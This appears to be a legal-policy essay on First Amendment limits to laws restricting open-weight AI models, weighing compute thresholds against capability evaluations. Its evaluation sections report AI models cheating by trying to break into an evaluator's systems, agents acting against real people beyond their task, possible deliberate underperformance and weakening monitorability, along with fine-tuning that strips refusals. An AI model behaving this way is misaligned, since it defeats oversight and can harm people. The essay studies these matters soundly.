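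But turning a DNA sequence into a living virus takes a good deal of skilled work. Someone has to order the pieces, assemble them, grow the result and find out whether it works. Blackman and Flores's point about human judgment in gun printing would be more persuasive here. Scientists also publish sequences for one another to study, as they did in 2005 with the complete genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The Third Circuit noted that design files do not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code, and it did not decide their status.

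A court could rule either way on pathogen design. The government is more likely to win if the statute covers only designs a machine could build from directly, and if testers judge them by what the resulting organism would do. It would lose that advantage with a rule against models that "generate information about dangerous viruses."

When a model explains a weapon recipe in words, including which materials to buy, what to do with them and how to fix mistakes, every case against the function argument applies. The harm depends on a reader's understanding, as with the recipe in *Corley*. The answer imparts specialized knowledge, as in *Holder*, and the tester has to judge its substance.

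The government's best precedent for a recipe is *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), about a currency-trading program called Recurrence. Its sellers told customers to follow its buy and sell signals "with no second-guessing", and the Second Circuit held that signals used in this way were not protected speech even though they were in words. But the ruling rested on how the sellers had marketed the program, and the court accepted that the signals could well be speech for a customer who treated them as advice. The ruling therefore fits chatbots less well, since people question them, argue with them and ask for reasons, even if a terrorist with no training might obey one step by step. The mushroom book is a better comparison. Two readers relied on it, ate the wrong mushrooms and needed liver transplants, and the Ninth Circuit still treated it as expression. If the First Amendment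 covers weights at all, a trigger based on recipes would probably be content-based.

The real bills mix these capabilities. The FRONTIER Act, for example, puts help with weapons and autonomous cyberattacks in a single definition. Its drafters could reduce the legal risk by giving each capability its own clause and its own legislative finding, so that a court could strike down the weapons clause and leave the cyberattack clause in force. The remaining clause might still cover the largest general-purpose models, which are likely to be good at both, but it would not cover a small chemistry model tuned to explain nerve agents and unable to hack anything.

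### Borrowing from the age-verification case

Supporters of a weapons trigger can fall back on the Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. Applying that definition requires looking at content, yet the Court, in a six-to-three opinion by Justice Thomas, used intermediate scrutiny.

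He reasoned that the First Amendment protects sexual material that is obscene for children only when adults see it. States may keep it from children, and that power includes the ordinary means of using it, such as asking for proof of age. Adults have no right to avoid the check, so he concluded that the burden on them was incidental to regulating something the First Amendment does not protect.

AEI's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* criticizes Thomas for sidestepping the method he set out ten years earlier in *Reed*, which would have led to strict scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court used a stricter test in 2004, when it held that a federal law meant to protect minors was likely unconstitutional. So a law can now define its coverage by content and still get the easier test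 in at least one situation.

Sponsors of a weapons trigger could try to fit it to the same pattern by limiting it to models that produce unprotected speech and describing the loss of the models' other uses as incidental. In 2024, before *Paxton* was decided, Salib and his co-authors wrote in Lawfare that the dangerous capabilities in SB 1047 would "almost certainly" fall within categories the Court lets governments restrict, such as speech integral to crime or speech that materially assists foreign terrorists.

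Instructions for a crime usually lose First Amendment protection because of what the instructor knows or intends. In *United States v. Featherston* (1972), the Fifth Circuit upheld convictions for teaching a militant group to make explosives, under a statute that required the teacher to know or intend that the lesson would be used for civil disorder. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), the same court threw out a verdict against a magazine after a teenager died imitating a practice it had described. Federal law also makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to further a violent crime or knows that the particular student intends to use it for one. A developer who posts weights for everyone usually has no such intent and no particular student in mind.

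Even a trigger limited to unprotected speech would be harder to defend if it banned release than if it required an identity check. The Texas law still lets adults visit the websites once they have shown identification. Thomas described the earlier cases that applied strict scrutiny as involving laws that kept adults from the material altogether, and a ban on release would keep the weights from everyone. A rule requiring identity checks for downloads would be closer to the Texas law, and Defense Distributed already screens its customers in a similar way. However, such a rule would protect very little, because a single approved user could repost the file.

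The decision may not extend beyond pornography. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), an article in the *Cato Supreme Court Review* by one of the lawyers who represented the websites, argues that the holdings' logic and explicit terms limit them to "harmful to minors" material. This reading is persuasive, even though a losing lawyer has reason to read the case narrowly. It's hard to think of other speech whose protection depends on the age of the audience. Instructions for making anthrax, for example, are just as dangerous when the reader is an adult.

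*Chiles v. Salazar*, the conversion therapy decision, makes the fallback harder. The Supreme Court's summary of the case describes the unprotected categories as narrowly drawn, with a long historical pedigree, and an AI model's technical advice has no such pedigree. Under the decision, courts also ask whether a law regulates speech in the case at hand, even if it mostly covers conduct. In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch recalled Paul Cohen, whom California prosecuted for disturbing the peace because his jacket bore a vulgar slogan against the draft. Brawlers also disturb the peace, but Cohen's only "conduct" was the slogan. The Court then cited *Holder* for the same point. Even if a weapons trigger is valid for self-directed cyberattacks, the government would therefore still need to defend it separately when applying it to a model that only explains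 things.

*Chiles* alone should not decide the matter, because Colorado's ban favored one viewpoint. Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but wrote separately that a more viewpoint-neutral law might raise a harder question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). A ban on releasing models that can teach people to make nerve gas is viewpoint-neutral.

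### Surviving strict scrutiny

If a court does find the trigger content-based, it will apply strict scrutiny. Thomas wrote in *Paxton* that strict scrutiny serves its purpose only if laws almost never survive it. Laws have occasionally survived it, and the Court upheld the law in *Holder* under a test that was at least close to it.

Preventing mass death is a compelling interest, so a challenger would attack the evidence that releasing a particular model would cause it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors because the state had only studies showing a weak correlation with aggression, and the Court said that ambiguous proof was not enough. In *Holder*, it was more lenient and accepted the government's informed judgment about threats that nobody could document completely. A court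 would be more likely to follow *Holder* the more it saw the law as a matter of national security. A capability trigger provides some evidence because it applies only after a finding about the model in question, but that finding is only as reliable as the test behind it.

The government would have good answers to several less restrictive alternatives. Punishing an attacker afterward does not help the victims of a plague, and users can train away the safeguards in a released model. Developers could also point out that DNA synthesis companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the government would have to show what such screening misses. The capability trigger has an advantage over a compute trigger because it already allows the alternative a challenger would most like to propose, which is letting a developer publish a model after removing the dangerous ability. That advantage would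 disappear if the ability could not be removed without ruining the model.

In 1979 a federal court in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar material, and no appeals court reviewed the order.

A weapons trigger could fail for the same reason that case collapsed. Under strict scrutiny, a law is vulnerable if it leaves much of the same danger unregulated, and a developer could argue that the ban prevents little by showing that an equally capable model was already free to download. The government's chances are therefore best with the first model to reach a given capability, if the statute covers only weapons that can kill large numbers of people and counts only help that nobody can get elsewhere. Even a trigger based on recipes might survive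 under those conditions, though it would probably fail without the statutory limits.

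## How well training compute tracks dangerous capability

Even if a court found a compute trigger content-neutral, the government would have to justify it under intermediate scrutiny. It would need evidence that releasing very large models is dangerous, that the threshold picks out the dangerous ones reasonably well, and that a narrower rule would not work. Two Supreme Court decisions on neutral laws, the first a win for the government and the second a loss, show how much proof that takes.

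When the cable television case *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* returned to the Supreme Court in 1997, the justices had already called the channel rules content-neutral but had not decided whether the facts justified them. Congress had held three years of hearings, and the trial court had spent another 18 months building a record of tens of thousands of pages. The Court upheld the rules by five votes to four. It said judges should defer to Congress's predictions if Congress "has drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence".

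The majority also measured the burden. Cable systems had met their obligations with spare channels 87 percent of the time, and 94.5 percent had not dropped any programming. Broadcast stations had gained 5,880 channels, and the cable industry conceded that operators would drop most of those stations without the rules. The burden therefore closely matched the benefit. Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenting U.S. Supreme Court justices, agreed that Congress deserved deference on economic predictions but said judges had an independent duty to check its reasoning.

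Massachusetts lost the second case, over its law keeping people at least 35 feet from abortion clinic entrances. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court found that the law stopped far more speech than was needed to keep entrances clear. Eleanor McCullen, who quietly offered women alternatives to abortion, could no longer get close enough to talk to most of them. Crowding was mainly a problem at one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, and the state could not cite any prosecutions under its narrower laws since the 1990s. The Court required the state to prove that less burdensome measures would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier".

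That last requirement is awkward for a compute trigger, because its supporters recommend it largely for being easy to apply.

### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler make the best technical case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They consider training compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. Training compute correlates with capability and risk, and it is easy to measure and verify.

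*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a model's prediction errors fall quite smoothly as developers increase training compute along with data and model size. Its practical abilities also improve, but sometimes in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and accuracy rose well above chance only once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think all-or-nothing tests produce these jumps. The article argues that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

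Under *Turner*, this evidence would probably support inferring that the largest models deserve attention first, but it gives much weaker support to a ban on releasing them. Heim and Koessler say that regulators should use compute to decide which models to evaluate, but should not use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. The institute's article also describes a threshold as a filter for further scrutiny. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want states to be able to replace the metric as well as update the number.

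Mistakes are more tolerable when a compute threshold is used as a filter than as a ban, because a developer whose harmless model is wrongly selected has to pay for an evaluation instead of being barred from publishing the model.

### How fast a capability falls below the threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then related each model's score to its training compute:

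> capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps when the training method stays the same, and b measures how good the method is. k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

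That figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the annual reduction ranged from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on which Llama generation they used to estimate k. An earlier study of 231 language models, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds this to three. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of three to sixty across several estimates.

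Suppose that a dangerous capability first requires C operations, the legal threshold is T, and efficiency improves g-fold each year. After t years the capability requires C/g^t operations. It reaches the threshold when C/g^t equals T, which gives:

> t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

| Compute first needed (C) | Threshold (T) | Time until it reaches the threshold, g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
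| 10^27 | 10^26 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 3.1 years | 1.9 years |

In the first row, the compute version of the hypothetical statute would stop the first developer from publishing a model with the dangerous capability. Seven months to a year later, someone else could train an equally dangerous model with 10^26 operations and publish it legally.

The law would therefore delay the release of dangerous capabilities, not prevent it permanently. The delay could be valuable if the government used the time to stockpile vaccines or fix vulnerable software, and a government lawyer would do better to defend the threshold on that basis than as a permanent barrier. But the burden on speech would outlast the benefit, because the law would still block the release of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations after developers could legally publish equally capable models trained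 with less.

The formula assumes that the rate of improvement is constant and that the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same rate as the compute needed for general ones. It also ignores that some improvements help only when a training run is already large. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, one analysis attributed a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023 mostly to such improvements, leaving a gain of only about 2.6-fold that didn't depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers, in which one technique saves almost nothing at 10^20 operations but cuts the requirement fourfold at 10^25. Developers working just below a threshold of 10^26 would get most of these gains, but a university laboratory training at 10^22 might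 not, so the formula probably underestimates how long it will take for a dangerous capability to become available to very small developers.

### Claude models below 10^26

The threshold has already missed some leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that these included models that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only most of that year's releases.

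Anthropic keeps its weights private, but under the compute version of the statute it could legally have published the weights of every Claude model below the threshold, regardless of test results.

The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss quite capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

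These disclosures make it harder for Congress to claim that a threshold of 10^26 separates the most capable models from the rest, though they don't show that any model below it was too dangerous to release. When the Biden administration chose the threshold in 2023, every known model was below it, and that was still true at the end of 2024. A legislature that adopted the same threshold in 2027 would have to explain why it had ignored a leading developer's own records.

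### Capability that the count leaves out

Besides improving algorithms, developers can add capability in ways that a compute total may not include. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Developers now rely much more on later stages, including training models to reason through problems.

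Kaplan's data show how much the later stages can matter. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet made almost the same prediction errors after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model after pre-training but scored 137 on the same index, against 149 for o3. (The companies measured the errors on different data, so only comparisons within one company mean much.)

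*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques a developer could use to stay below a threshold. The paper is meant to repair thresholds, and Pistillo also co-wrote the institute's earlier article in favor of them.

A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then use 2 × 10^25 more to fine-tune it for general performance. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, but the order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. SB 53 counts all of it. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, because general performance starts to improve measurably at about that point. But even a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve a narrow skill. In one of their examples, the model Minerva got much better at mathematics after extra training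 that took less than a tenth of the original compute. If the same is true of virology, the 15 percent rule would leave out the most dangerous fine-tuning.

**Reuse of existing models.** In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an older one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar methods can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. A distilled model that took 4 × 10^25 operations could match one trained from scratch with 4 × 10^26, but only the second would exceed the threshold.

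Developers can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it, which uses an estimated 20 to 76 percent less compute than training the larger model from scratch. For a model that would otherwise need 3 × 10^26 operations, a 20 percent saving leaves it at 2.4 × 10^26, still above the threshold. A 76 percent saving brings it down to 7.2 × 10^25, below the threshold, so the developer could publish it.

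A model often does better if it can use more computation at run time, by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can make up for roughly 100 times less in training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) gives the example of a capability that normally needs 10^26 training operations but only 10^24 if the model does more work at run time. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, confirms that agents given more computation solve harder tasks.

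Run-time computation is especially hard to deal with when the weights are public. A company that hosts a model can limit how long the model works on each request. People who download the weights can use as much computation as they can afford, and the developer can't know how much that will be when deciding whether to publish. With a thousandfold increase in computation, a one-cent answer would cost ten dollars, which would stop many people but hardly a well-funded group.

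Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for all four techniques, in some cases by adjusting the compute total for the estimated saving. The adjusted figure would track capability better, but it would weaken the main legal argument for using compute, because a count of operations comes from hardware records, while multiplying a distilled model's total by ten produces an estimate of how good the model is likely to be. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed for this purpose, so a court might not regard them as substantial evidence for a particular multiplier.

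### Small biology models

Specialized biology models fall below a general compute threshold because a model that learns only from DNA or protein sequences doesn't need to spend computation on law, cooking or computer code. A model trained with 10^24 operations is at one percent of a 10^26 threshold, and it would still be well below the threshold if Congress lowered it tenfold.

Executive Order 14110's lower threshold of 10^23 operations covered such models, but it depended on the subject of their training data. Congress could keep the rule content-neutral by applying 10^23 to every model. That would restrict models about as large as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and many that students and small companies use today.

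A challenger would ask why a law meant to prevent biological attacks leaves out models built for biology. The government could reasonably answer that a specialist model may produce a dangerous sequence, but its user still needs the training to turn it into a virus, whereas a large general model might guide a beginner through the whole process. Under intermediate scrutiny, Congress can address one part of a danger and leave another for later. It would still need evidence that large models provide that guidance, and the amount of compute used to train them does not show that they do.

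### Lowering the number

Legislators could respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold. A single tenfold cut, from 10^26 to 10^25, would offset ln(10)/ln(g) years of algorithmic progress, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. That is about 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually and 1.3 years if it improves sixfold, after which the same problem would return.

The cut would also cover many more models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 above 10^25 at the end of 2024. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, raised this objection to Anthropic's draft bill, which reportedly uses 10^25. He wrote in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI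 Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Congress could instead write a schedule into the law that lowers the threshold every year at the expected rate of progress. At g = 6, a threshold of 10^26 would drop to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Errors in the rate would compound. If Congress assumed sixfold progress and the true figure was threefold, the threshold would be four times too low after two years and would block models well short of the intended capability. If the two figures were reversed, the threshold would be four times too high and would miss dangerous models. Published estimates of the rate differ by much more than the factor of two in this example.

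Even a perfectly accurate schedule would cover more developers each year, because ordinary companies would become able to afford a level of capability that once required a giant one. Computing hardware gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this would cut the cost of training to a given level almost fourfold a year.

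Epoch AI points out that compute-based rules will have to either cover a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. The FRONTIER Act allows the threshold to be raised but not lowered. Raising it would keep the law focused on a few leading companies, but Hyperdimensional's 2024 newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute and fall outside the law.

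Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an international plan in which governments would ban training above a set amount of compute and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The research restrictions might slow the drift and keep the threshold useful for longer. In the United States, they would also raise a more serious First Amendment problem than a limit on releasing weights, because a scientist who publishes a better training algorithm is explaining an idea to other scientists.

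Lowering the compute threshold for a release ban makes the ban fit the government's goal less closely. *McCullen* forbids a law if a substantial part of its burden on speech does not advance that goal. If a threshold of 10^25 blocked 200 models and only ten could help someone make a weapon, the developers of the other 190 would have a strong argument under that rule. In *Turner*, the government successfully defended a law by showing that most of the stations it helped needed that help. The government could make a similar defense here only if it tested the models and found that most were dangerous. But if officials can test the models, a developer will propose banning only the ones that fail, and under *McCullen* the government would then have to prove that testing would not work.

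## How well evaluations identify models too dangerous to release

A government defending a capability trigger has to show that evaluations, which measure what a model can do, identify dangerous models reasonably well. Evaluations can produce useful evidence, but turning a score into a legal finding requires several debatable choices.

### From a score to a finding

OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the tests. An official applying the capability version of the hypothetical statute would need to go through similar steps:

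1. Choose the harm. OpenAI's safety policy asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. A model that does has "High" capability.
2. Choose a task that stands for the harm. Testers can't ask volunteers to grow a pathogen, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. For one test, scientists wrote out 52 laboratory protocols they had used themselves and described what happens when someone gets a step wrong. The model has to find the mistake.
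3. Draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They might give the model a web browser, let it try many times or train it further.
4. Compare the result with a baseline. Twelve biologists with PhDs answered one question on each protocol, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile score as its marker. It also tested other models to see what a release would add.
5. Set the cut-off, by deciding which scores amount to a dangerous capability.

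According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the High capability threshold. Wallace and colleagues describe such decisions as holistic because they also depend on safeguards and how an attacker might use the model.

The effect of a law against releasing models that "outperform experts" would depend heavily on which test officials picked. On a set of open-ended questions about biological threats, OpenAI put expert performance at about 20 percent, so a model could beat the experts by scoring 25 percent. On a multiple-choice test, the expert baseline was 80 percent.

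The cut-off also depends on facts outside the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that whether a capability is acceptable can depend on how strong a society's defenses are. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. By its reasoning, an official who finds a model too dangerous is partly judging, for example, how well DNA suppliers screen their orders, and a developer could challenge the finding with evidence about those suppliers.

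### What others could turn the model into

Developers often test a model in the form they will publish. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, gives results on 88 safety tasks, with another AI model grading the answers, and on 311 tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Tests like these measure how the published model behaves, which is most of what an evaluator needs to know about a hosted service, because the owner keeps control of the model. But anyone can retrain open weights, so the evaluator also has to consider what the model could do after retraining.

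On the open-ended questions about biological threats, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored above the expert baseline. An official who tested only the original version would have missed this capability.

Tse and colleagues want evaluators to judge open weights by the most that a well-resourced group could extract from them, and to set lower cut-offs than for hosted models. One skilled team can strip out the safeguards and post the result, so the people who misuse a model don't need those resources themselves.

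Evaluators still have to decide what kind of attacker to assume. Wallace and colleagues assumed one with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. More models would fail the evaluation if the law assumed a richer attacker, so the choice of attacker partly determines how much speech the law restricts.

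Wallace and colleagues simulated that attacker by first rewarding gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained it to answer biology questions with a web browser, using specialist datasets and protocols into which another model had inserted errors. They compared the result with OpenAI's own o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below High, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

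The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model with browsing.

The cybersecurity training had even less effect. Training on 264 hacking puzzles barely improved scores on harder, professional puzzles. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live system.

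METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the method for OpenAI but did not assess the merits of releasing the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their software tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. But they also acknowledge that they did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison overstates what gpt-oss added by understating what those models could already do.

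Wallace and colleagues also found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did without browsing or extra training. That finding supported release, but they warn that a series of small steps could eventually reach a dangerous level even if no single release adds much. A law that counts only the help each new model adds may never stop such a series, while a law with a fixed cut-off will block models whose equals anyone can already download.

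### Removing the danger first

A capability trigger is easier to defend if a developer whose model fails can remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing knowledge related to biological threats from the data before training. The stricter version of their filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with such threats, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. A gentler version used a second program to keep some of the harmless ones. They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and compared them with one trained on the unfiltered data.

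The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology and about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked them with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from papers on the missing topics. The material was still hard to teach them, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

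The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, so a determined group could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training material would be harder, since the public dataset they used, along with related ones, cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A second kind of safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt.

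*Deep Ignorance* used small, fairly weak models. A successor, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and becomes more effective as models grow. It also calls filtering a blunt instrument that should not be the only safeguard, and says that it still needs study in models with more than 7 billion parameters. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists as open questions whether filters can spare harmless science and whether they reduce the help a model gives with hazardous tasks.

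Milder filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut.

Filtering training data is therefore a promising way to comply with a capability trigger, but a developer has to do it before training. A developer that learns from a government test that its finished model meets the trigger may have to pay for the whole training run again. Congress could require filtering from the start, but a law specifying which scientific papers developers must leave out would be open to Paradis's argument that choosing training data is expressive.

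### Missed dangers and false alarms

The government has a weaker claim that the law prevents harm if evaluations miss dangerous models. The law is also harder to defend under *McCullen* if evaluations flag harmless models, because it then suppresses them for no benefit.

Testers miss dangers when they stop too early. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) studied six defenses meant to keep people from retraining open models for harmful purposes. Researchers usually test such defenses against an attack of fixed length, but Zloczower and colleagues continued for three passes through the harmful training data. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. One defense still kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks damaged the model's general abilities. Even so, a developer that relied on the shorter tests could tell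 a regulator in good faith that its safeguards were durable when they were not.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 advanced models. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports the institute's finding that these models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology. Once nearly every new model beats the experts, an expert baseline no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. A law that kept the old cut-off would ban the release of almost every new model. If officials dropped the test instead, they would have no evidence until someone built a harder one.

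Some high scores overstate a model's abilities. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on their biology test, a public benchmark with four options per question, gave a score of 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Models can also cheat. In a cybersecurity test that staff at the UK AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The institute regards the cheating it detects as a lower bound on the amount that occurs. Inflated scores could lead officials to ban a harmless model, although an attempt to break into the evaluator's systems is a separate reason for concern.

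Even when a model gets a high score without cheating, the score may be weak evidence of real-world harm. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins for important steps in an attack. A model's ability to spot an error in a written protocol does not show that a novice could follow its advice in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues similarly say that poor performance on their simulated networks strongly suggests that a model lacks the skills for an autonomous cyberattack, but good performance does not prove that it is dangerous. Evaluations like these are better at ruling out dangerous capabilities than at establishing that a model is dangerous, which is what a release ban needs them to do.

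False alarms are a bigger problem if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 100 tested models are dangerous, and that a test catches eight of them but also flags a tenth of the 90 harmless ones. Officials would block 17 models, nine of them harmless. A second, more demanding test for those 17 would reduce the number of harmless models blocked but add delay.

Evaluations are also uncertain because models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently in real use. Tse and colleagues write that advanced models increasingly distinguish between the two settings. In January, CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the UK institute's findings, said that models could underperform on purpose when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of their trying to do so spontaneously. However, UK AISI's *How AI systems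 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, warns that several properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

Training a model on the test task, as OpenAI did, may help because it rewards the model for performing well. If doubts remain about whether the model showed its full ability, a reassuring result is weaker evidence that the model is safe. But the government would have trouble using that doubt to justify a ban, because a court that demands proof of a real danger is unlikely to accept a suspicion that applies equally to every model.

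### A finding that comes late

Under a compute trigger, a developer can know before training starts that it will not be allowed to publish the weights. Officials can't make a capability finding until there is a model to test. By then the developer's staff, business partners and outside evaluators may have copies, and someone may have leaked the weights.

Developers can create time for testing by widening access gradually. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in 2026 by first letting selected security partners test it, then widening access, and publishing the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends widening access at each stage only when the evidence supports it. Both companies chose this approach voluntarily, and a company in more of a hurry could skip it.

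Testers may also be unable to run evaluations when they are needed. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK institute, AI agents took action against real people that went beyond their task. After reporting the incident in August 2026, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During that time, a law requiring a passing result from those tests before publication would have delayed developers for reasons unrelated to their models, while a law banning only models already found dangerous would have let them publish untested ones.

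Findings also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Published weights stay the same, but people develop better tools and training methods for using them, so a model that passed in March might fail in September. A model that failed might also pass later if vaccines or software defenses improve. A ban that expires unless officials test again, like the FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders, is therefore easier to justify than a permanent one, although an expiry date does not help with a model that passed and is already public.

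### Measuring the danger more directly

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI evaluation still lacked a rigorous science. Supporters of a capability trigger can accept this and still argue that even an imperfect evaluation is meant to measure the ability that could cause the harm. An official who has watched a particular model break into a practice network can give a judge specific evidence about that model, whereas under a compute threshold the judge has to infer danger from what large models tend to do.

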